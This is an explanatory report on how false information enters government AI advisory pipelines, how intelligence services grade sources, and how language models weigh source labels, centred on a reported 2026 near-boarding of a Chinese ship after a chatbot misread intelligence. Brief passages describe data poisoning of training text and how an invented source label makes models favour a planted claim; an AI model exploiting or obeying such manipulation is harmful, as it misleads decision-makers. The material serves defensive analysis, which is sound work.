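# Provenance, source grading and data hygiene for government AI advisors

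## What feeds a government AI advisor, and where can false information get in?

Governments now use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise reporting, answer analysts' questions and draft assessments on foreign and security matters. Here, "advisory pipeline" means the data that trained the model, the document stores and live searches it draws on, the user's question, the model itself, and the report someone writes from its answer. False information can enter at each of these points, by accident or because an adversary put it there. Intelligence services, software firms and regulators have controls for some of these points, including grades for sources, signed records of a file's history, separation of secret and public material, lists of approved sources, and rules requiring sellers to describe their training data.

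### The Chinese ship

An American case from 2026 shows how the chain can fail. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) says that an intelligence report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews, retelling the CNN story, gives this sequence. An analyst at a special operations command took intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's cargo manifest (its list of declared goods) and put it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open-source (publicly available) material with classified signals intelligence (from intercepted communications and other emissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the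 standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out.

Commanders began preparing to board the ship. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, two of CNN's four sources described armed personnel getting ready, and others confirmed that aircraft were already in the air. Only after this did other officials recheck the underlying data, find that it did not support the identification of the cargo, and learn that the identification came from a chatbot. They called off the operation before anyone boarded, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage.

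CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, which tool the analyst used, or whether that tool was a commercial chatbot or a government one. The ship's name and the exact date are not public. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that there is also no information on what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not answer CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, had not responded when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how Beijing would have reacted.

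Everything public about the case goes back to those four anonymous people. Newspapers on several continents have repeated the story, and two groups in Congress have cited it in letters, but none of them adds a new witness to the central facts. A reader who counted each outlet as confirmation would be making the mistake that intelligence officers call circular reporting, in which one claim arrives by several routes and seems independently confirmed. The story is still plausible, since it comes from four people, its details fit together and no one has denied it, but it counts as only one report.

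Press accounts suggest that the claim that the ship carried nuclear components lost its sourcing on the way to commanders, though this is an inference and no investigator has published a finding. The claim began as a chatbot's reading of several items. It reached commanders in a familiar format, and officials had to reopen the file to learn where it came from. No account mentions enemy deception, such as China or Iran forging the manifest or planting material for the chatbot to find.

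### How a model gets its information

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, they feed it an enormous body of text, mostly from the public web. Software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After trillions of these steps, the weights hold a great deal of information about the world but no index of its sources. A claim from a central bank's statistics and one from a hoax site are blended into the same weights.

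Developers then tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as sample answers that people wrote or rankings of competing answers, until it behaves like an assistant. Customers can tune it again on their own material.

Both stages end before the user types anything, so the weights go out of date. Retrieval is the usual remedy. In a common version, software splits stored documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its subject matter, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists, and pastes them into the model's input next to the question. The model then writes its answer from the combined text. Because the software matches only on subject, a forged cable about a ship's cargo matches a question about that cargo as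 closely as a genuine one does. Unless the software labels each passage, nothing in the combined text distinguishes an intercept from a blog post.

Security services often want the advisor to run on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the public internet. This does a lot to protect confidentiality (keeping data from being disclosed), because secret questions stay on the network. It does less to protect integrity (keeping data from being corrupted), because although outsiders can't feed the model new material over the web, its weights still reflect whatever web data it was trained on before it was installed.

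### Six entry points

Pretraining is the first place where false information can get in, and the hardest for a government to inspect, because it happens on a company's machines before the government buys anything. The web contains honest errors, outdated facts and propaganda, and researchers have shown that an attacker can plant text there for models to learn from (data poisoning). Selling a model as a government product changes little at this stage. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior US official who told CNN that the internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, analysts on secret networks use models trained on much the same web text as the public's.

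Tuning uses less data than initial training, so each example has more influence on the model. A company's own preferences also enter at this stage, either by design or through the people it hires to rank answers. The Pentagon plans to have companies train models on classified data, which would allow errors in secret reporting to enter at this stage too.

Missing or outdated records in the document store can mislead a model even when nothing in the store is a deliberate lie. In late February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not exchange data. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, later asked for inspector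 general investigations. They cited public reports that a targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in a strike in Minab, Iran, apparently the same strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish that claim. The extent to which AI was to blame is disputed. In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blame humans. In either account, a record that should have stopped the strike did not reach the people who needed it, and a model that reads the same store will miss whatever the store lacks.

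An assistant also takes in live information from sensor feeds and from web searches that it runs while it answers. Anyone can publish a web page. Sensors are harder to fool, but ships, for example, broadcast their own identity and position, and a crew can falsify both. The volume of data also makes checking harder. More than 179 data feeds flow into the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for operations, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). She says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. At that rate, one person working round the clock would have about seventeen seconds for each target.

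The user's question also supplies facts. In the ship case, the analyst gave the chatbot the reporting on the manifest. Nobody has published the wording of the analyst's question, but it matters. Many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses, so asking which items on a list could serve a weapons programme encourages the chatbot to name some. A leader may also question a chatbot directly, without an analyst. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* describes a letter in which Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia cite public reports that President Trump spent hours with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in December 2025 and asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro.

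The sixth entry point is the model's own output, once somebody files it as a new source. This step did the most damage in the ship case. A wrong answer is a small problem on one analyst's screen, but a bigger one in the format of an official report, which Ynetnews observes is the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to relying on. If the report then goes into a document store, the next assistant can retrieve and cite it, and the error appears to have a second source. American officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before they use it in operations. Rules on keeping the evidence are also loose. The US National Archives tells agencies to keep AI inputs and results as records when they rely on them for decisions or official business, but FedScoop notes that each agency decides for itself when this applies.

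A model can also introduce false information itself, by misreading genuine inputs or by making a claim that none of them supports, which is called hallucination. That may be what happened with the manifest.

### What the systems in use can read

GenAI.mil has the widest reach of any AI assistant in the US military. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini model and cleared it for unclassified material that still needs protection. It advertised that the assistant's answers draw on retrieved documents and Google Search as well as the model's training. More than 1.3 million personnel used it within five months, according to the department's count reported in TechRadar. False information can enter such a system through every entry point described above, including the public web.

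Maven is closer to operations. Software from contractors, including the data company Palantir, takes in satellite data, signals intelligence and much else. During the Iran war, Anthropic's Claude sifted the results to flag potential targets, according to several sources in Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. It is less clear which model does that work now. CBS News reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had cancelled Anthropic's contract after a dispute over limits on military use, and had allowed six months to remove its products. The Pentagon was also turning to other suppliers. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists a reported deal for Grok in February and a partnership with NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon in May. Access to Maven keeps widening. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Responsible AI office filled 3 of 10 jobs*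 cites a DefenseScoop report of 20 October that the Marine Corps has told units at every level to give authorised personnel their own accounts. The same article reports that the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, found that the Pentagon division in charge of responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February.

Models have also been moving onto classified networks. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 Microsoft offered OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks, pending accreditation. By January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy called for giving leading models to three million military and civilian personnel "at all classification levels". What a model on such a network can read depends on what its hosts connect to it. The chatbot in the ship case worked with signals intelligence from government databases. This suggests a government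 system, because a public chatbot cannot reach those databases, but the analyst could have pasted the material into a public one. CNN's sources did not settle which kind was used.

Some older tools did much less. Linda Weissgold, the CIA's deputy director for analysis until 2023, recalled in Fortune that the agency used software to alert analysts outside working hours. The alerts could not describe the event, because the description would be classified, so analysts learned only that there was something to come in and look at, and they still had to read the source.

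Outside the United States, NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in 2025 for its operational command. Since 2023, Singapore's civil service has had a chat assistant named Pair, which officials may use with material at the lower levels of classification.

### Three questions that people confuse

Where an item came from, how reliable its source is, and whether it is true are separate questions. An item from a reliable source can still be false, and each control in the pipeline addresses only some of these questions.

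The first question is about provenance, the record of where an item came from and what anyone has done to it since. A provenance record for the ship's manifest might show who issued it, how Special Operations Command Pacific obtained it, and that a chatbot interpreted it before the report went out. The record could be complete and accurate even if a smuggler had issued the manifest with false contents.

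Source reliability measures how far a source's past record and access to information justify trusting it. A shipping agent with years of honest paperwork rates well, but he can still copy down a client's false statement. A source with a record of lying also sometimes tells the truth.

The third question is the one commanders care about, and no record or grade can settle it. Analysts instead estimate the answer from how well a report fits with other reporting, and they call the result information credibility. This is why NATO's Admiralty Code grades reliability and credibility separately. In the ship's case, only a look inside the hold would have shown the truth. CNN's sources say the nuclear claim was false, but the public still does not know what was on board.

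A polished report makes origin, quality and truth hard to tell apart, because readers take its format as evidence of origin, the origin as a sign of quality, and the quality as a sign of truth. The table lists the controls that apply to each entry point for false information.

| Entry point | How false information gets in | Control aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Errors, stale facts, propaganda or planted text on the public web | Training-data disclosure by the seller; the buyer's own tests |
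| Later tuning | Slanted or poisoned examples; the developer's preferences | Disclosure of tuning data; separate model copies for classified material |
| Document store | Forged, outdated or missing documents | A curated corpus (checked before use); source grades; provenance records |
| Live search or sensor feed | Pages that anyone can publish; false signals; doctored images | An allowlist of approved sources; signed provenance for media; separation of open from classified inputs |
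| User's question | Leading premises; material pasted in without its source | Grades and origins that travel with pasted material; logs of questions |
| AI output filed as a source | A model's misreading in the format of a finished report | A visible label for AI use; links to the original items; a rule against counting the output as a further source |

If the manifest and the intercepts were genuine, the controls in the first four rows would have let the ship report through. The officials who stopped the boarding applied the last row's control by hand, when aircraft were already in the air.

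## How do intelligence services grade sources, and how well does it work?

Western intelligence services mostly grade reports with the Admiralty Code, which uses a letter for source reliability and a number for information credibility. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* traces it to 1939, when Britain's Director of Naval Intelligence wanted to evaluate large numbers of reports from ships, agents and allied services without writing a long caveat for each one. NATO later made the code a standard, and police units and corporate security teams now use it too.

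### The two scales

The letter sums up a source's record over many reports, while the number applies only to the report being graded. This table condenses NATO's 2016 definitions.

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence, and a spotless history | 1 | Confirmed by other sources: independent confirmation, logical, agrees with other information |
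| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, valid reports most of the time | 2 | Probably true: no confirmation yet, but logical and in line with other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: real doubts, some valid reports in the past | 3 | Possibly true: no confirmation, reasonably logical, agrees with some other information |
| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts, some valid reports in the past | 4 | Doubtful: possible but not logical, and no other information on the subject |
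| E | Unreliable: a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: not logical, and other information contradicts it |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The wording of the grades has changed over the years. The 2003 edition of the NATO standard, which Dragos copied out for an online research group, describes an A source as "tried and trusted". Older US Army manuals used the same two scales but called the number "accuracy".

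The officer who grades a report must grade the source and the information independently. A completely reliable source can pass on something improbable (A5), and an unreliable one can pass on something that others have confirmed (E1). If officers based the number on the letter, these combinations would never appear and the number would add no information.

F and 6 mean that the grader lacks information, so they should not be treated as the lowest grades. An F source has no record, so it may be better than an E source, which has a bad one. Every new source starts at F, whether it is a first-time informant, an unfamiliar website or a foreign service whose reporting nobody has yet checked. A 6 means that the officer has nothing to compare the report with. According to Pangea Research, F6 is the most common grade for publicly available material, and this is a weakness of the code because a long-established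 account with a verified owner and an anonymous account created that morning both get an F.

The credibility scale is the messier of the two because it combines three tests in one number: whether anyone else has confirmed the report, whether it makes sense, and whether it agrees with other reporting. Suppose two agents who have never met both report something that looks absurd. Their agreement suggests a 1 and the absurdity suggests a 4 or 5, and the definitions give no rule for choosing between them. Grades 4 and 6 are also hard to tell apart, since an officer with no other information on a subject could defend either.

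### How to read a B2

A B2 report comes from a source whose past reports were mostly accurate, with some errors or gaps. Its content is plausible and fits what the service already knows, but nobody has independently confirmed it. If someone later does, the service can regrade the unchanged report as B1.

The code does not record the source's motive or the age of the information. It also gives each source a single letter across all subjects, although a source who is reliable about shipping schedules may know nothing about centrifuges.

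The code also attaches no probability to B2, so readers supply their own. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains how likely an event was if a report of it carried a given grade. Their average answer was 81% for B2, 73% for B alone and 79% for 2 alone.

### The American alternative: describe the source

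Analysts in the US intelligence agencies work under directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for analysis. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) lists the five main ones as objectivity, independence from political considerations, timeliness, use of the available sources, and a set of tradecraft standards. Directive 206 covers sourcing. Under the two directives, analysts should describe their sources in words instead of using the Admiralty Code's letter and number. The US Army, however, printed the Admiralty scales in its 1971 and 2006 field manuals.

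Instead of giving a hypothetical source a B, an analyst might describe him as a port clerk who has direct access to cargo records, has reported accurately on shipping for six years, is paid by the report, and heard this item from a colleague. The reader then learns that the clerk has a motive to keep producing reports, and that his good record rests on direct access he didn't use for this item. But a description takes longer to write and read than a grade, two analysts may phrase it differently, and software can't sort a thousand reports by it.

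How well the descriptions work is harder to say, because the public research is mostly about using Directive 203 to score finished analysis. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* tests the directive as a way to score reports on problems that come with all the information needed to solve them. The experimenters can therefore compare the reports with a correct answer, but the test has little bearing on sourcing because it involves no doubtful sources. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) writes that agencies judge analysis by whether it met tradecraft standards, whether it proved accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. He considers none of these methods perfect.

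The American rules also have an independence problem. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) note in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* that ODNI advises analysts to state the probability of an event and their confidence in that estimate independently. But the two constrain each other. An analyst who puts an event at 99% leaves almost no room for error, so she cannot sensibly say that her confidence is low.

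### Graders let the letter choose the number

The earliest evidence on how officers use the Admiralty Code comes from an Army field exercise. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), whose results Samet summarises, looked at the short reports that units entered into a computerised command system. Fewer than half were graded. Of the graded reports, 87% had matching letters and numbers (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and B2 alone made up 74%.

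When three-quarters of graded reports carry the same grade, the grade does little to help a reader choose between them. Irwin and Mandel (2019), two critics of current grading methods, suggest that officers favor B2 because it presents the information as valuable and the source as trustworthy without making the officer look overconfident or uncritical. An officer who gives an A1 is more open to blame if the report turns out to be false.

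The matching grades don't prove that officers graded carelessly. Good sources produce more true reports than bad ones, so even a perfect grader would often give matching grades. Samet himself argues that when an officer knows only who the source is, the source's record is the best available guide to whether the report is true. We can't tell from the exercise how much of the match came from this real link between source and accuracy, and how much came from the graders.

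Samet also describes a follow-up in which Baker and Mace compared the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the answers their school considered correct. The officers differed from the school about 15% of the time on reliability and 49% of the time on accuracy. A flow diagram that led them through simple questions to a grade did not help. *The structure of combat intelligence ratings* (Miron, Patten and Halpin, 1978), a report for the Army's research institute, examined which grade influences the other. According to Kelly and colleagues' summary, graders may use the source's reliability as a cue to the report's credibility, but not the reverse.

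These findings are consistent with each other, since credibility is harder to grade than reliability, and an officer who is unsure of the credibility grade can go by the reliability grade he already has. But the school's answers are only expert opinion, and none of the work from 1968 to 1978 shows how services grade today.

### Readers disagree about what a grade means

After an officer grades a report, someone else usually has to interpret the grade. Samet studied 37 captains who were close to finishing an intelligence course, 21 of whom had used the code before, for about a year on average. They did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart.

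In one task, the captains imagined that the enemy would attack one of two camps. A report named each camp, and the captains saw only the reports' grades, such as A3 and C1. In each of the 100 pairs, one report had the better letter and the other the better number. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. When they gave probabilities to all 25 combinations from A1 to E5, a one-step drop in the number had about the same effect as a two-step drop in the letter. On average, they gave an A5 report 38% and an E1 report 75%.

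Miron and Samet together therefore point to a problem, because readers rely mainly on the number and graders appear to base the number partly on the letter. Readers who think they are relying on a judgement about the report may often be relying on the source's reputation.

The captains also disagreed about how much each grade was worth. Their interpretations of both "possibly true" and "fairly reliable" ranged from a 40% to an 80% chance. Only ten treated the two scales as independent, as the manual required, while the other 27 expected a good letter to come with a good number. When asked, 24 said they could not truly judge the two separately.

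The same captain could also contradict himself. Kelly and colleagues report that when Samet compared the captains' camp choices with the probabilities they gave, the answers were ambiguous or inconsistent in one-third of cases. For example, a captain might pick the A3 report over the C1 report in one task and then give C1 the higher probability in the other. Samet himself described each captain's readings as relatively consistent and saw the differences between captains as the main problem. His figures probably overstate the captains' consistency a little, because 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions gave incoherent answers and he had already dropped them.

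Mandel and colleagues (2023) tested whether mixed grades such as A5 and E1 are especially hard to interpret. They showed analysts the same grades twice and asked each time how likely the information was to be accurate. The two answers were closer together for matched grades such as A1 and E5 than for mixed ones, which suggests that mixed grades confuse people. But the two experiments included only 57 analysts in total, and the result depends on how researchers measure error. For example, they must decide whether a change from 5% to 10% is as serious an error as a change from 50% to 55%. The 2023 scoring rule gave larger errors to answers near the middle of the range, where answers for mixed grades tend to fall.

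Kelly and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, with 74 analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six grades, one at a time, with no message attached. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They rated everything except trustworthiness twice. The researchers also changed the scoring rule to one that mildly penalises extreme answers.

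The earlier pattern disappeared. In both groups, answers varied least for half-matched grades such as A3 and C5. Among the analysts, answers varied most for the fully matched grades, A1 and E5. The result was similar when the team applied the new rule to the 2023 data, where average error was 0.20 for half-matched grades, 0.23 for mixed ones and 0.30 for matched ones.

The new rule is biased against extreme answers, much as the old one was biased against middling ones, so its results don't show that A1 is harder to read than A5. It is fairer to compare C3 with A5 and E1, because all three attract answers near the middle. In the 2023 data, C3 had the smallest error of the three, but the difference was statistically significant only against E1. The paper describes the evidence as inconclusive, which seems right.

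The study's other results are firmer. Samet's captains gave most weight to the number, but in 2025 the letter and the number had roughly equal weight in most of the ratings. Participants gave more weight to the letter when rating trustworthiness, even though the letter grades the source and the question was about the information. Analysts rated E1 as somewhat more accurate than A5. The public answered much as the analysts did, which suggests that people read these grades more with ordinary judgement than with training. However, not all the analysts were specialists in the code, and only 62% said they were familiar with it.

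Neither study shows how analysts treat grades on real reports. Participants in the 2025 study rated grade codes without reports, and Samet's captains were given only an imagined attack as context. A working analyst has the report's text and background, and can often call the person who assigned the grade.

### Is a crude scale better than none?

Defenders of the code can answer much of this criticism with Samet's own data. The captains disagreed about what each grade meant as a percentage, but they largely agreed on the order of the grades, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between pairs of captains (1 would mean identical orderings). Samet also cites earlier work by Meeland and Rhyne, who found very similar rankings among collectors, analysts and users of intelligence. A scale that puts reports in roughly the same order for everybody is useful for deciding what to read first and what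 to follow up. It also survives translation and fits in two characters, which matters when a service handles thousands of reports a day and shares them with allies.

I think this defence holds for sorting but weakens when somebody has to act. An officer deciding whether to board a ship needs to know whether "probably true" means 55% or 90%, and he can't learn that from agreement on the order of grades. The claim that a crude scale beats none is also less well tested than it sounds, because neither Samet nor Kelly and colleagues included a group working without grades.

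Critics mostly want to replace the code with numbers. Samet proposed that officers give a single probability that a report is true, based on everything they know, including the source's record. The service would still keep a running score for each source, perhaps a separate one for each subject, to help it manage collection. He cites NATO analysts who had argued that numbers would suit automated systems and mean the same in every language. Irwin and Mandel (2019) also recommend numerical probabilities, along with a list of questions for officers to consider when evaluating information.

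Numbers would remove the ambiguity of "possibly true", but they would not improve the judgement behind it. About 70% of the reports that officers mark as 70% likely should turn out true, and Samet expected formidable problems in getting officers to that standard. A reader who sees 75% also can't tell whether it stands for a strange claim from an excellent source or a confirmed claim from a poor one, and those two call for different checks.

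Others would keep verbal grades but change the categories. Kelly and colleagues describe Icard's proposal for a nine-cell grid that classifies the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) sets out a formal procedure for sorting messages into descriptive categories of this general kind. A category for dishonest sources would at least separate liars from incompetent sources, which the letter E groups together.

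### Circular reporting

The top credibility grade depends on independent confirmation, and this is where circular reporting does its damage. A little arithmetic shows how much.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a ship is carrying weapons. A report then arrives that it is. Assume that such a report is four times as likely to turn up if the weapons are aboard as if they are not. Under Bayes' theorem, the analyst multiplies the odds by four, which makes them 1 to 1, or 50%. If a second report of the same quality arrives from a separate origin, the analyst multiplies by four again. But if the second report only repeats the first, it would have turned up whether or not the ship was carrying weapons, so the odds should stay the same.

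| What the analyst has | Correct odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two reports with separate origins | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two reports with one origin | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three reports with separate origins | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Three reports with one origin | 1 to 1 | 50% |

An analyst who mistakes one origin for two is therefore 80% confident when the evidence supports 50%, and a third copy raises the error from 30 points to 44. Reports can also be partly independent. If two dockworkers each saw part of the cargo and then talked it over, the second report adds some evidence, but less than a report from an independent witness would. If it doubles the odds, the analyst should end at 67%.

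Reports that repeat a single source rarely look like copies. For example, a ship's officer might tell his story to a journalist and to an agent of an intelligence service. The service shares the agent's report with an ally, describing the agent vaguely to protect him. The newspaper prints its article, and the ally's embassy summarises it in a cable home without naming it. An analyst in the allied capital now has a foreign intelligence report, a news story and a diplomatic cable that all agree, but all three come from the same officer. Secrecy makes the problem worse because services remove the details that would expose the common origin.

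Grading each item separately doesn't catch this. The allied service and the newspaper may both deserve a B, since both faithfully passed on what they heard. The error comes when someone sees three agreeing items and changes the credibility grade to a 1. Samet's captains gave a C3 report a 60% chance of being true and a C1 report 87%, so a mistaken confirmation would have raised their estimate by 27 percentage points. The 2003 and 2016 definitions both require a different source for a 1, but an officer can only apply that rule if he can trace each report to its origin. The same mistake was possible in the Chinese ship case, where the formatted report was built from the chatbot's reading, so the two were a single claim.

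### When an enemy controls the trusted source

A source's letter grade reflects its past reliability. If an adversary takes control of the source, by arresting an agent and forcing him to cooperate or by breaking into a communications system, the grade stays the same until the service notices. An adversary gains more by controlling a source with a better grade.

Source grading helps protect analysts from weak sources, but it also makes a false report more persuasive when an adversary plants it through a trusted one. Suppose analysts think a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and they treat a report from an A source as multiplying the odds by nine and one from an untested source as multiplying them by one and a half. A false report would raise their estimate to 69% if it came through the A source, but only to 27% through the untested one. If the adversary would send the report whether or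 not it was true, it has no value as evidence and the estimate should stay at 20%. If he would send it only when it was false, the analysts should lower their estimate.

A deceiver can also protect a source's grade. According to Pangea Research, a source loses its A through a pattern of poor reports, not a single miss, so a deceiver can send true but harmless material for months and then use the trust it earns to pass one lie. Britain did this to Germany in the Second World War with Juan Pujol, a double agent known as Garbo. His handlers let him warn the Germans of the Normandy landings too late for the warning to be useful, which raised his standing. He then told them that the main attack was still to come at Calais, and they awarded him the Iron Cross.

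The independent credibility grade is supposed to guard against this. A lie from an A source that clashes with other reporting should get a 5, and the clash should start an inquiry. But if officers base the number on the letter, as the studies of graders suggest, the lie gets a 1 or a 2 and no inquiry starts. A careful deceiver will also try to confirm the lie by planting it with a second source he controls. The analyst would then have an A1 report, which Samet's captains gave a 96% chance of being true. This time the two reports really would have come through separate channels, but both would have originated with the deceiver.

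When a service discovers that a source has been captured, it can quickly downgrade the source, but the source's old reports still carry the old letter grade, and analysts have already based judgements on them. In two experiments on how analysts respond to new information about source reliability, analysts were less likely to change their judgement significantly when they had a lot of material to work through. To find every assessment that a captured source affected, a service needs a record of which reports went into which conclusions, and a two-character grade does not contain one.

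## Can an AI system grade sources and weigh the grades?

An intelligence service that receives thousands of reports a day has good reason to hand some of the grading to a model, especially since human graders tend to base a report's number grade on its source's letter grade. The model would have to judge how much to trust each source and give that judgement the right weight when sources disagree. Public tests of both skills mostly use news sites and invented documents instead of agents' reports or intercepts, so their results apply only partly to intelligence work.

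### Rating news outlets

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked them to call each site reliable or unreliable, without defining either word. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, which assesses news sites on editorial standards, transparency and accuracy.

The models were good at identifying sites that NewsGuard rates unreliable, agreeing on 85% to 97% of them depending on the model. They did worse on sites it rates reliable, of which GPT-4o mini rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. Nearly half the sites in the test were unreliable, so wrongly rejected sites made up a smaller share of rejections than they would in a collection with fewer unreliable sites. If a government collection held 1,000 sites and only 100 were unreliable, GPT-4o mini would,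 at the same error rate, wrongly flag 288 reliable sites and correctly flag at most 97 unreliable ones, so about three-quarters of its flags would be mistakes.

The models were also less accurate in the middle of the scale. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that sorts outlets into low, medium and high credibility, had also rated 916 of the sites. The models often matched more than 90% of its low and high ratings, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the medium sites unreliable. An officer needs the most help with these sources, the Cs and Ds.

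Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models also rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues attribute this to training data rather than a partisan stance. They think extremist language and misinformation often appear together in that data, so a model can mistake a sound conservative newspaper for a conspiracy site because the two share vocabulary. All the outlets were based in five English-speaking countries, so the skew may not run in the same direction in the Turkish or Indonesian press.

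The most useful result for a government buyer came from a version of the test in which the models saw only each site's web address. Scores use the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. Google's Gemini scored 0.78 from the address alone and 0.86 with the page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79, so reading the page hardly helped it. Most of the rating seems to come from what the model learned about the outlet's name in training.

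That isn't necessarily a fault, since a letter in the Admiralty Code also sums up a source's reputation. But relying on reputation only works for sources that people have written about. A first-time informant or a week-old website has no reputation for the model to have learned. An officer would give such a source an F, but the models in this test didn't have that option.

People without training did worse. Loru and colleagues had 50 volunteers in Rome and a set of Gemini-based agents assess Italian news sites using the same steps, then compared their answers on 27 of the sites. The volunteers' answers were unrelated to NewsGuard's. The agents identified every unreliable site, but they also rejected 77% of the sites that the volunteers trusted. The sample was small and included no intelligence officers, who would be a fairer comparison.

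The ratings used to check an AI system's source grades are also open to dispute. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that read images as well as text judge eight news brands, describes Media Bias/Fact Check as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. It treats a match with those ratings as agreement with one professional standard, not as proof about any outlet.

### What a source label does to the answer

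A model that can rate a source may still ignore the rating when it writes an answer, and early evidence suggested that it would. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave models a yes-or-no question with two paragraphs, one supporting each answer, and recorded which one the model's answer followed. The models favoured relevance to the question over signs of credibility. When the researchers asked the models directly which paragraphs were convincing, the replies had little to do with which paragraphs the answers had followed. So an official learns little by asking an assistant whether it takes account of source quality.

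Labels clearly mattered in later experiments that put named sources on the documents. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,440 pairs of fact tables about invented people, places and events, so that the models couldn't know the answers from training. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The paper measured how far a model's probability for each answer moved once each table had a source attached, and "preference" here means only that movement.

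The models largely agreed in ranking government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured popular sources over obscure ones. But every model favoured a table with any source, even an invented social media handle, over a table marked as having none. Someone who plants a false claim can therefore make models more likely to favour it by inventing a source.

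The ranking did not hold when a claim appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues compared one government table with a conflicting claim from social media, the weakest source type, and presented the conflicting claim in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
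| One table that named both users | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, all the models switched to the social media claim. A second witness added only about four points to the effect of repetition alone, and when both witnesses appeared in the same table, the models mostly stayed with the government. They seem to have responded to the amount of text and barely to the number of people behind it. This mistake makes circular reporting dangerous, and it also leads a model to give real corroboration too little weight when it takes up only one line.

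The test forced the models to pick an answer without reasoning step by step, and Schuster and colleagues caution that another set-up could give different results. They also tried adding the option "Can't be answered", the sensible reply to two equally plausible tables, but most models rarely chose it. Llama 3.1 8B gave it under 2% probability, although Qwen2.5 32B gave it 46% with sources shown and 59% without.

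None of these labels was a grade. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing one. It gave 12 models stories with the same content under different outlets' names and asked which met higher journalistic standards, then replaced the names with credentials. Models consistently favoured journals with a higher H5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent papers. Other credentials had less consistent effects. Some models favoured accounts with more followers and others favoured accounts with fewer, and "K years old" often had a different effect from "established in year Y", although the two meant the same. A service can't assume that a model will read "B" as "usually reliable", and should test the exact wording it plans to use.

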